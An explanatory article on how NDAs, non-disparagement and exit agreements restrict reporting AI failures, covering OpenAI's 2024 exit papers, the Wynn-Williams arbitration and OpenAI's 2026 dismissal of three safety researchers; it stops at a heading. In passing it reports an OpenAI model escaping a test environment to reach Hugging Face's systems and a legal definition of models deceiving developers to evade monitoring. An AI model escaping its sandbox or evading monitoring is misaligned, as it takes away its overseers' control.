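# Contractual limits on who may report AI failures to regulators or the public

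## What an AI failure report is and how a contract can block it

An AI failure report is a witness's account of an AI system going wrong, given to someone such as the company responsible, a regulator or a journalist. Contracts often limit such reports. AI developers ask current and departing staff, outside testers and business customers to accept agreements that restrict what they may reveal and to whom, and anyone who opens a chatbot account also accepts terms. Some of these restrictions protect legitimate interests, while others are legally unenforceable.

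In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and the model sometimes leaves out a drug allergy. An engineer at the developer notices the omissions in the logs, the hospital's doctors notice them on the ward, and an outside tester with early access to the next version reproduces them. All three know roughly the same thing, but the engineer signed a confidentiality agreement on joining, the hospital accepted a services agreement, and the tester agreed to a set of access terms. Those agreements, and the laws that override parts of them, determine what each may say and to whom.

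### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside the limits its operator set. Official definitions tend to be narrower. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, limits the word "incident" to events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Under these definitions, the missing allergy is a hazard until the drug harms a patient, and an incident afterwards.

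California's law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, sets a much higher threshold for a "critical safety incident". The definition in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The hospital's fault would very probably not qualify, even if it killed someone. A particular statute may therefore not cover a report that any safety engineer would want to read.

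### The clauses and what each one restricts

A confidentiality clause, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person from sharing the information it covers, which can be defined very broadly. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the NDA as a promise not to disclose anything that the holder of confidential information shares or that the signer discovers from that holder, including internal procedures.

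A non-disparagement clause forbids negative statements about a company, even true ones based on public facts. An engineer who comments critically on a newspaper story about the allergy fault may therefore breach the clause without revealing anything secret.

Terms of use are the standard conditions a person accepts to use a product or service. They mostly restrict what users do rather than what they say. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, contain no secrecy clause, but they ban reverse engineering, automated extraction of the model's output and bypassing safety measures. A user may post a screenshot of one bad answer, but systematic testing to find out how often it occurs can break the terms.

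A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers any form of business, scientific or technical information that meets these conditions, from formulas to program code. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, even facts an employee has memorised can qualify, so leaving the documents behind does not fully protect the employee from a trade-secret claim.

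But trade secrets are only part of what contracts usually cover. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders distinguishes them from "confidential information", meaning anything non-public about the company. This includes internal discussions, as well as details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. An NDA would normally cover an email in which managers debate whether to fix the allergy fault, though a rival probably couldn't build anything with it.

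Arbitration is a private procedure in which an arbitrator, instead of a judge or jury, makes a binding decision. An arbitration clause changes how disputes between a company and someone who reports a failure are resolved, but does not itself forbid the report. OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* takes effect when a person submits a job application, and it sends claims about whistleblowing, retaliation and trade secrets to a single arbitrator, one claimant at a time. It expressly allows people to report to government agencies. But a retaliation case that would have produced a public court file may leave little public record if it goes to arbitration. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes such clauses as a way for companies to keep disputes out of public view.

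### Who receives the report

Five kinds of recipient matter:

- the company itself, through a manager, a hotline or the board;
- a regulator or other public authority;
- an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation or researcher, not employed by the developer, that tests its models or examines its incidents;
- a journalist;
- an incident database, a collection of AI incident records compiled from news, volunteers or mandatory company reports.

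Whether an engineer may report an AI failure depends on who receives the report, because the same clause may be lawful when applied to one recipient and void when applied to another. In general, a contract cannot bar a report to the authorities, but it may well bar an identical report to a newspaper.

Under US trade-secret law, protection for a disclosure depends partly on who receives it. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter gives immunity from trade-secret liability to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects a person who discloses the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity does not cover giving the same information to a reporter. California's rule for frontier developers, in FindLaw's text of the Labor Code, also specifies recipients. A developer's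 contracts may not stop covered employees from taking certain serious concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or incident databases.

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, what it says and who receives it. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, or another penalty imposed because someone made a report. In Britain, the UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* defines the term. According to the *protected disclosure* entry in the handbook of the FCA, the financial regulator, a worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of several kinds of failure, and must make the disclosure in the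 public interest. These include danger to an individual's health or safety as well as crimes and breaches of legal duty, so the allergy fault could qualify even if nobody had broken a law. The recipient still matters, and the annotated guide in *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, from the British whistleblowing charity Protect, treats disclosure to an employer and disclosure to a legal adviser under separate sections of the statute.

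Protection is patchier in the United States. GAO notes that whistleblower laws there generally protect employees who report to the government, rather than to the public or the press, and cover only certain industries or kinds of wrongdoing. But under guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if their belief was reasonable and in good faith.

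### How a contract silences, in four steps

A contract silences someone by creating a duty, setting a penalty for breaching it, giving the company a way to detect a breach, and shaping what the signer believes would happen after one. This can work without a court ever becoming involved.

The limits of the confidentiality duty are often vague, so the signer has to guess what it covers. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement, a standard contract for business customers, protects business, technical and financial information that either side labels confidential or that the other side should reasonably understand to be confidential. The customer owns the model's output, which suggests that the hospital could publish a faulty summary if patient privacy allowed it. But the agreement also forbids either side from making any public statement about their relationship without written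 permission. The hospital would at least have to ask its lawyers before naming its supplier in a description of the fault.

Penalties range from a closed account to the loss of a large sum of money. Some come from the contract, and others from the power a company has over people who depend on it. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, note that AI companies give staff much of their pay as equity in a private company. Employees often need a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, to turn that equity into cash. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers also put at risk vested equity, which employees had already earned. Dismissal is the more familiar penalty. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust" and that they accused the company of putting corporate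 interests ahead of safety.

The table sets out the usual pattern. Individual contracts vary, and some of the restrictions are unenforceable against some recipients.

| Person bound | Document signed | What it forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee | Exit agreement | Revealing confidential information; sometimes any criticism of the company | Lawsuit; in some agreements, loss of vested equity |
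| Current employee | Confidentiality agreement, often with an arbitration agreement | Passing internal information to outsiders | Dismissal, lawsuit, possible exclusion from tender offers |
| Outside tester | Access terms, sometimes with an NDA | Testing beyond the agreed limits; under an NDA, revealing protected findings | Loss of access, lawsuit |
| Business customer, such as a hospital | Services agreement | Revealing the supplier's confidential information; in OpenAI's 2025 version, unapproved public statements about the relationship | Court order, damages, suspension of the service |
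| Individual user | Terms of use | Reverse engineering, automated extraction, bypassing safeguards | Suspended or deleted account |
| Person who settles a claim | Settlement agreement | Often, discussing the terms or the underlying facts | Claim for breach of contract |

A penalty deters only if the company can find out who spoke. Specialists from two organisations told GAO that employers in many workplaces can monitor staff communications and may find evidence of a report. Contract terms can also make discovery more likely. Under the OpenAI Services Agreement, a customer legally required to disclose confidential information must make reasonable efforts to notify the other party first, where the law allows. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, an account opened with a work email address may move into the employer's business account, whose administrator can then read its contents. Reporting to a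 public authority reduces the risk of exposure but does not remove it. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, told GAO that they warn confidential sources that certain enforcement proceedings may reveal their names.

Companies gain from clauses that no court would uphold when employees believe the clauses are binding. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed considered that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage disclosures even when they are unenforceable, because employees may not know this. Employees may have to pay a lawyer to find out, and two specialists named legal fees as a separate deterrent. The specialists came from six organisations that assist whistleblowers or advise employers, and their testimony does not measure how many reports NDAs prevent.

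There is better evidence on non-competes, which bar people from joining a rival after they leave. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tended to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes, including their own, were enforceable. This mistake probably led some to pass up better jobs. The same error seems likely with NDAs, although the clauses differ and calling a regulator is a different decision from taking a new job. If anything, someone considering a report has less reason to test the clause than someone who would gain a salary by doing so.

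### What secrecy legitimately protects

Companies have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Trade-secret law practically obliges them to use confidentiality agreements, because information stops being a trade secret if its owner fails to take reasonable measures to protect it. A developer that let every employee discuss its training methods freely could lose its legal claim against a competitor who copied them.

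Security is another reason. A model's weights, its numerical parameters, are worth stealing, and a detailed account of how a company monitors its model would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. The case for delaying disclosure is clearest for vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet. Sayidali and colleagues recount how an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Publishing the technical details of such an episode before the vulnerability was fixed would show others how to exploit it.

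Secrecy can also protect users' privacy. The logs in which the engineer spotted the missing allergies contain the medical notes of patients who never agreed to appear in a news story. The OpenAI Services Agreement treats a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential information, so its confidentiality clause protects the hospital as well as the developer. Perset and colleagues also intend countries to share incident information without overriding laws on privacy, intellectual property and security.

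GAO also mentions reputation as a business purpose, but it is a weaker reason for secrecy. False accusations can do real damage, but defamation law already addresses them. A true account of a serious failure will usually make the company look bad, so a clause that protects reputation in general will tend to cover the reports that matter.

Critics of these contracts mostly object to their breadth. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Quartz), except to the companies that might be failing to address them. Trade secrets, security and users' privacy can justify withholding particular details, delaying publication or limiting who receives the report, but they seldom justify silence on the whole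 subject. A regulator can learn that a model omits allergies, in which version and how often, without seeing source code or a patient's name. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards is harder to share safely, so even a conscientious reporter might want to tell the developer first and the public only after the problem is fixed.

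## Exit agreements that bind former employees

If the engineer who noticed the missing allergies resigns, the developer can no longer dismiss or demote the engineer, but an exit agreement may still restrict what the engineer can say about the failure. Many departing employees sign one. These agreements usually trade severance pay for a release of claims (a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job), and they often restate the duty of confidentiality. Some also add a non-disparagement clause.

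### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The best-documented exit agreements in the AI industry are those OpenAI used until May 2024. Piper (2024) first described them in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. A few days later, Vox published a second story with copies of key documents.

OpenAI bound departing employees through the agreements that had granted their equity, which consisted of units in a holding company called Aestas instead of ordinary shares. Under those agreements, anyone who left with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. OpenAI reminded leavers of this condition in its departure letter. According to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, signed the letter.

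The release was a much longer contract than the simple waiver of lawsuits that even a careful reader of the grant agreement might have expected. It included an arbitration clause, limits on recruiting former colleagues, a broad promise not to interfere with the company's business, a non-disparagement clause, and a confidentiality term that covered the release itself.

Departing employees also had less time than the letter implied. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer, explain an unusual equity structure and decide whether to risk possibly millions of dollars.

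In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, Piper wrote that the non-disparagement clause forbade former staff from criticising OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence breached it. This secrecy made the clause more effective. If a former safety researcher politely declined to discuss the company, a journalist could not tell whether the researcher had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. People considering a job at OpenAI also couldn't easily learn about the clause from former staff.

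Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI could also exclude those who didn't sign from future tender offers, leaving them unable to sell units they still owned.

It is doubtful that a court would have enforced all these terms. A contract generally needs consideration, which means each side must give something of value. Vox pointed out that departing employees received only equity that had already vested, so they were arguably promising silence in return for property they already owned. OpenAI could have answered that the units had carried the condition from the start, but the original condition mentioned a release of claims, which is hard to read as including a lifelong ban on criticism. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and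 unusual".

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, although he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. The New York Times valued the equity at about $1.7 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

His refusal left him free to speak in June 2024, when he and other current and former employees published the open letter on a right to warn. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there", where "there" meant artificial general intelligence. The remark gave away no trade secret and described no internal document, so an ordinary confidentiality agreement would hardly have restricted it. Under the exit agreement, it could have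 cost him everything he had earned.

By then OpenAI had already backed down. On 18 May, the day after Piper's first report, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people did not sign. He also apologised for the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

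The documents Vox published a few days later made that harder to accept. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on the holding company's incorporation papers of 10 April 2023. Vox found that several passages in those papers gave the company almost unlimited power to take back former employees' equity or block its sale. In a 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Altman's signature proves that he approved the power, but not that he knew how the staff handling departures were using it, and Markov's declaration is one side's evidence in a bitter dispute.

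The reversal was fairly thorough. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and to drop non-disparagement from its standard departure papers. The main exception was for mutual clauses, where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Gizmodo cited a Bloomberg report that the release covered most former staff.

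OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms but did not release anyone from confidentiality. A former engineer could now call the company careless in public, but could still face a claim for describing the logs that led to that opinion. For reports of specific AI failures, confidentiality matters more than non-disparagement. The change mostly freed people to give their general judgement of the company, which is useful to the public but hard for a regulator to act on.

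### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. The Washington Post published the allegations the same month, after Senator Charles Grassley's office supplied the letter. The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to waive their right to whistleblower awards.

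The alleged waiver of awards matters because an award is one of the few ways a person can gain financially from reporting, and a departing employee who gave it up would still bear all the risk. The SEC can pay a whistleblower up to 30% of the fines it collects. Fortune (2023) explained that the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, Rule 21F-17, can also apply to companies that make departing employees forfeit these awards.

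The letter asked the SEC to require OpenAI to produce its agreements, notify affected staff of their rights and pay a fine for each improper contract. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The complaint has no publicly known outcome, so the allegations remain untested, although the exit papers Vox published make it easy to believe the general claim that the agreements were drafted too broadly.

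### Anthropic's severance terms and what is known about 2026

Like OpenAI, Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on the online forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such a clause to vested equity. This difference is important because departing employees can turn down severance pay without losing anything they have already earned.

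McCandlish conceded that routinely using the clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and wrote that the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. People who had signed one were free to say so, and he expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He also promised that Anthropic would not enforce an old clause against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. A former employee with a different complaint, such as one about business conduct, would have had less assurance because the promise referred to safety.

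The terms that departing employees sign in 2026 are much harder to establish. None of the main developers appears to have published its current exit agreement. OpenAI publishes its arbitration agreement for job applicants, but that document does not show what they will sign when they leave. The 2024 promises also concerned standard papers, so a company can still negotiate a non-disparagement clause with a particular executive in return for a large payment. If that clause is itself confidential, outsiders will probably not hear of it. The public evidence for current exit terms is therefore two companies' descriptions of changes they made more than two years ago.

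### Why earned equity still gives an employer leverage

Vesting is meant to end an employee's dependence on the employer for equity already earned. It largely does so at public companies, where former employees can sell their shares on an exchange soon after leaving. Former employees of a private company also own valuable equity, but they can't sell it without the company's cooperation.

Equity in OpenAI's holding company shows how completely holders can depend on the company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) warns on its first page that the company may never make a profit and may reinvest its cash flow without any obligation to its members. Holders could not count on dividends, so a unit's practical value lay in selling it. Selling usually meant waiting for a tender offer, and the company decided when to hold one and who could take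 part.

Excluding former employees from a tender offer is in some ways a more effective threat than cancelling their vested units. Cancellation is conspicuous, can be challenged in court, and attracts bad press. An excluded former employee still owns the units, and the company can give an administrative reason for the exclusion or none. But the former employee also keeps the tax and investment risks, and if the company's value falls before the next opportunity to sell, the loss may be as real as one from cancellation.

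The company's leverage also lasts until the former employee sells their equity. Someone who left in 2023 and witnessed a serious fault in their final month might still have been weighing the next tender offer in 2025 when deciding whether to report it. A stock market listing would weaken this leverage once any initial ban on selling had expired. Lawmakers have proposed bills to stop companies clawing back equity from people who report, but a ban on clawback alone would not stop companies from excluding those people from tender offers.

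### What speaking can cost

A threat can work even if the company never carries it out. A former employee with $2 million of vested equity who believes there is a 10% chance of losing it all after speaking publicly faces an expected cost of $200,000 (0.10 × $2 million), plus legal fees.

Expected cost understates the deterrent for most people, because losing a given sum is worse when it is nearly everything they own than when it comes out of a large fortune. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. The last column of the table applies this assumption to a person with $350,000 of other savings, whose equity makes up about 85% of their wealth, as Kokotajlo's did. It shows the certain loss that this person would find just as bad as the gamble.

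| Believed chance of losing the equity | Expected cost | Equivalent certain loss for someone with $350,000 in other savings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $213,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 |
| 25% | $500,000 | $890,000 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,443,000 |

At a 10% risk, the cautious person would treat speaking as if it cost about $407,000, roughly twice the expected loss. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured what probabilities AI employees assume. The calculation does show that the relevant probability is the employee's own estimate. Even someone who knows that a court would strike down the clause may doubt that the company will go to court, since it can simply exclude them from the next tender offer.

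Exclusion would cost the former employee less but may seem more likely. If it delayed the $2 million sale by two years, the loss would be about $285,000 at a discount rate of 8% a year, even if the price stayed the same. With a 50% chance of that delay, the expected loss is about $143,000.

OpenAI reversed its policy and promised not to cancel vested units. If that promise lowered a former employee's estimate of the risk of losing their units from 10% to 1%, it cut their expected cost of speaking from $200,000 to $20,000. The cost would have fallen much less if they didn't trust the promise. Even $20,000 is a lot to pay for a warning whose benefits go almost entirely to other people.

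### Enforcement against Sarah Wynn-Williams

OpenAI has stated that it never took anyone's equity, so its agreements show how a company can threaten former employees but not what happens when it enforces the threat. The clearest recent case of enforcement comes from Meta. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, concerns the company's executives, its dealings with China and its treatment of teenagers more than AI, but the contractual mechanisms would be much the same for someone who left an AI developer.

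Her severance agreement prohibited "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and required disputes to go to arbitration. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports Meta's argument that she agreed to arbitrate when she accepted a $780,000 payout. Unlike departing OpenAI employees, she apparently received new money for her promise. She contends that she had no reasonable alternative to signing.

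Enforcement was fast. Meta applied for emergency relief on 7 March 2025, four days before publication. An arbitration body appointed an emergency arbitrator, who can make urgent orders before the full case begins. The arbitrator held a hearing on 11 March and ruled the next day. Wynn-Williams did not attend. Her lawyers allege that Meta sent notice of the hearing only to an old email address it knew she no longer used (Wynn-Williams, 2026, *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

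The order barred her from disparaging Meta or promoting the book, and required her to retract earlier critical remarks as far as she could. It did not bind her publisher, Macmillan, which had not signed the severance agreement. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the arbitrator ordered no action by Macmillan. The book went on sale and became a bestseller. The allegations reached the public, but the contract stopped her, the person best able to explain and defend them, from doing so.

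Meta disputes those allegations. A spokesperson told KQED that the book mixed old claims with false accusations and that the company had dismissed Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior". The spokesperson also said an investigation at the time had found her harassment allegations misleading and unfounded. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Meta accused her of concealing the book and avoiding the usual fact-checking, and said the ruling confirmed that the "false and defamatory" book should never have been published. But the part of the ruling KQED quotes rests on Meta's probable success in its "contractual non-disparagement claim". A company can win such a claim without proving any statement false, which makes the clause much more useful to it than defamation law.

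The order's effects went well beyond the book. When the emergency arbitrator refused to lift it on 31 March 2025, he suggested that Wynn-Williams could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe, because they might repeat her claims in public. She nonetheless testified at a Senate hearing nine days later. The distinction between informal discussions and testimony is important for anyone hoping to brief lawmakers about an AI failure, because much of what legislators learn comes from informal conversations long before anyone schedules a hearing.

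According to Wynn-Williams, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, along with other damages and her proceeds from the book. Sixteen breaches would cost her more than the $780,000 payout. In March 2026 Meta asked for further penalties of $1,500 per alleged violation of the interim order, after she spoke at events about subjects such as internet regulation and AI. She says she had told the organisers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or her book.

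The arbitrator now handling the main case warned her that she could breach the order by appearing anywhere she knew the book would be on sale, if her presence was likely to encourage sales. At the Hay Festival in Wales in May 2026, she sat silently on stage while the other panellists talked. Meta sought sanctions for this too, citing press reports that the publicity had raised sales. This account comes from her court filing, and Meta would no doubt describe the events differently. In September 2025 the company pointed out that she had not yet had to pay anything, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*. That fairly corrects reports that she was already being fined, but it also shows that a company can heavily restrict a former employee before collecting any money.

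Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a California federal court in June 2026, claiming that the arbitration order was invalid (Ortutay, 2026). Her lawyers argue that the order is an unconstitutional restraint on speech. They also rely on a 2022 federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid forced arbitration, which would not help most engineers with a safety concern. Meta described her lawsuit as a ploy to sell more books. The two sides argued before a judge in August. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October, but the interim order still restrained her in late November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

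The order has changed how she speaks even on permitted subjects. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which she described rehearsing sentences for fear of "which word will produce the next legal letter".

On 26 November 2026 she gave the Orwell Lecture in London, an annual lecture on politics and writing. She could not discuss her own case, so she talked about the imbalance between an individual and "a building full of lawyers", a phrase quoted in Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. Turning to AI, she argued that parliaments, courts and the press are outside the companies, while the "people who know are on the inside". The public, she said, is relying on people bound by contracts to warn it about the industry's most dangerous product.

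Wynn-Williams welcomed British prime minister Andy Burnham's plan to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely despite an NDA, but asked him to extend it to agreements already signed. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the plan would do little for the engineer who saw a model leave out a drug allergy, unless the engineer was also a victim of crime or harassment.

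## Confidentiality rules for current staff and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

An AI developer can punish a current engineer more easily than a former one. To punish a former employee, the company has to bring a legal case or exclude the person from a sale of equity. It can dismiss a current employee in an afternoon, and the employee must then decide whether to bring a case. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how this works and how little outsiders may learn about what the dismissed people did.

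### How the agreement and the information policy work together

A confidentiality agreement and an internal information policy usually govern what a current employee may reveal. The agreement typically covers almost anything non-public. The company writes the policy and can change it on its own. A typical policy sorts information by sensitivity and specifies who may see it, which devices and apps staff may use, and who can approve sending it outside the company.

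A typical agreement alone would forbid much of a safety team's ordinary work, because the team often has to discuss unreleased models with outsiders. The policy makes exceptions. Suppose the engineer who found the missing allergies wants an outside evaluator to examine the logs. Sending them is part of the job if someone with authority approves it and the engineer uses the channel the company has chosen. If the engineer sent them from a personal phone, the company could call it a violation.

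The policy is easiest to follow for documents, because a manager can read them before they are sent. But much of the work with an evaluator happens in calls and messages, where the engineer has seconds to decide whether an answer goes beyond what the manager approved. A cautious engineer will reveal less than the policy allows, while one who answers frankly has to rely on the company to interpret the policy generously afterwards.

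If the company suspects a leak, it can search its own email system, laptops and access records, but it has less power over personal phones. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to reveal personal messages and accounts, but they may still request material they reasonably believe is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Employees can refuse, though those under suspicion may fear that refusing will make them look guilty.

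Employment in California is normally at will, so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. The company doesn't have to prove a breach of the agreement before dismissing someone. It can cite a loss of trust, which is very hard to disprove. Its main legal risk is that a court or arbitrator later finds that it dismissed the person for an illegal reason, such as retaliation for a protected disclosure.

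### From a leaked article to three dismissals

The three researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined internal records of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during that investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced models.

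The events that led to the dismissals seem to have begun on 1 September 2026, when the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Astra's design improves performance but makes the model's reasoning steps less visible to humans. OpenAI reportedly suspected that someone had leaked internal design details and set out to find the source.

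Later that month, according to the same account, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had been in contact with an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and that the chats were set to delete messages automatically after a chosen time.

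OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news the same day. In its first statement, quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak later wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The phone inspection became public only in the second half of October.

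On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied leaking to The Information and warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

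The company had evidently seen these requests before the letter became public. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a research leader circulated an internal memo on 7 October that "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and stated, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI posted its public reply on 9 October. ABC News reported that the company attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust" and denied that they were about safety concerns or speaking out.

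### What each side says about the information

OpenAI publicly accused all three researchers in the same general terms, but they describe three quite different situations. The table gives their accounts, taken from the letter and posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | What the researcher describes doing | Authority the researcher cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Communicating with METR about the Hugging Face investigation | His role as technical contact, and company policies as they then stood |
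| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with an implication that he had leaked intellectual property | Sharing materials, with sensitive details removed, during work on cross-company commitments to keep models monitorable | Discussions with board members and senior executives, and regular checks with his managers |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | Accidentally opening one sensitive email, then telling the executive within minutes | Access granted for recruiting, which she had asked the IT department to remove |

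OpenAI's account is broader but vaguer. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If that is right, the single reason each researcher reports is incomplete, though the researchers could answer that nobody told them about the rest.

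Press reports also differ on what the information was about. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The later Wall Street Journal account describes suspected leaks of model designs to Greenblatt. The two accounts may or may not describe the same material. Infrastructure details could help an intruder, while a model's design would mainly interest rivals and people worried about whether the model can be monitored.

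The two sides may also be using "confidential" differently. Balesni wrote that he never shared company intellectual property, and the letter describes him removing sensitive details before sharing materials. Both could be true of an employee who still broke a policy covering everything non-public. For example, if a researcher tells a colleague at another organisation that a planned model will be harder to monitor, but not how it works, a rival could build almost nothing from that information. It may still be confidential under the policy, and it is what an outside safety researcher would most want to know.

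The letter's claims about authority are more cautious than those in the posts. According to the letter, the three do not "believe" they exceeded their mandates, and Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during an unprecedented investigation. Those phrases leave open the possibility of an honest mistake about the limits. OpenAI calls the same policies "clear". Without the policies' wording and dates, an outsider can't judge whether Korbak broke an existing rule or one the company set afterwards.

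The Signal chats are the most damaging part of the reported evidence, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Many people who work on security routinely use disappearing messages. OpenAI had also let Redwood's researchers examine its records that summer, so contact between its staff and someone at Redwood was not strange in itself. However, an approved investigation would normally leave a record, unlike a private chat with disappearing messages. The deletion also hurts the dismissed researchers, who may no longer be able to show that the messages were harmless.

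Greenblatt is the other witness to what the chats contained. METR, which could describe its dealings with Korbak, declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. The two sides' statements omit other basic facts. The researchers wrote that they did not know who had spoken to The Information. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

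### OpenAI's security case

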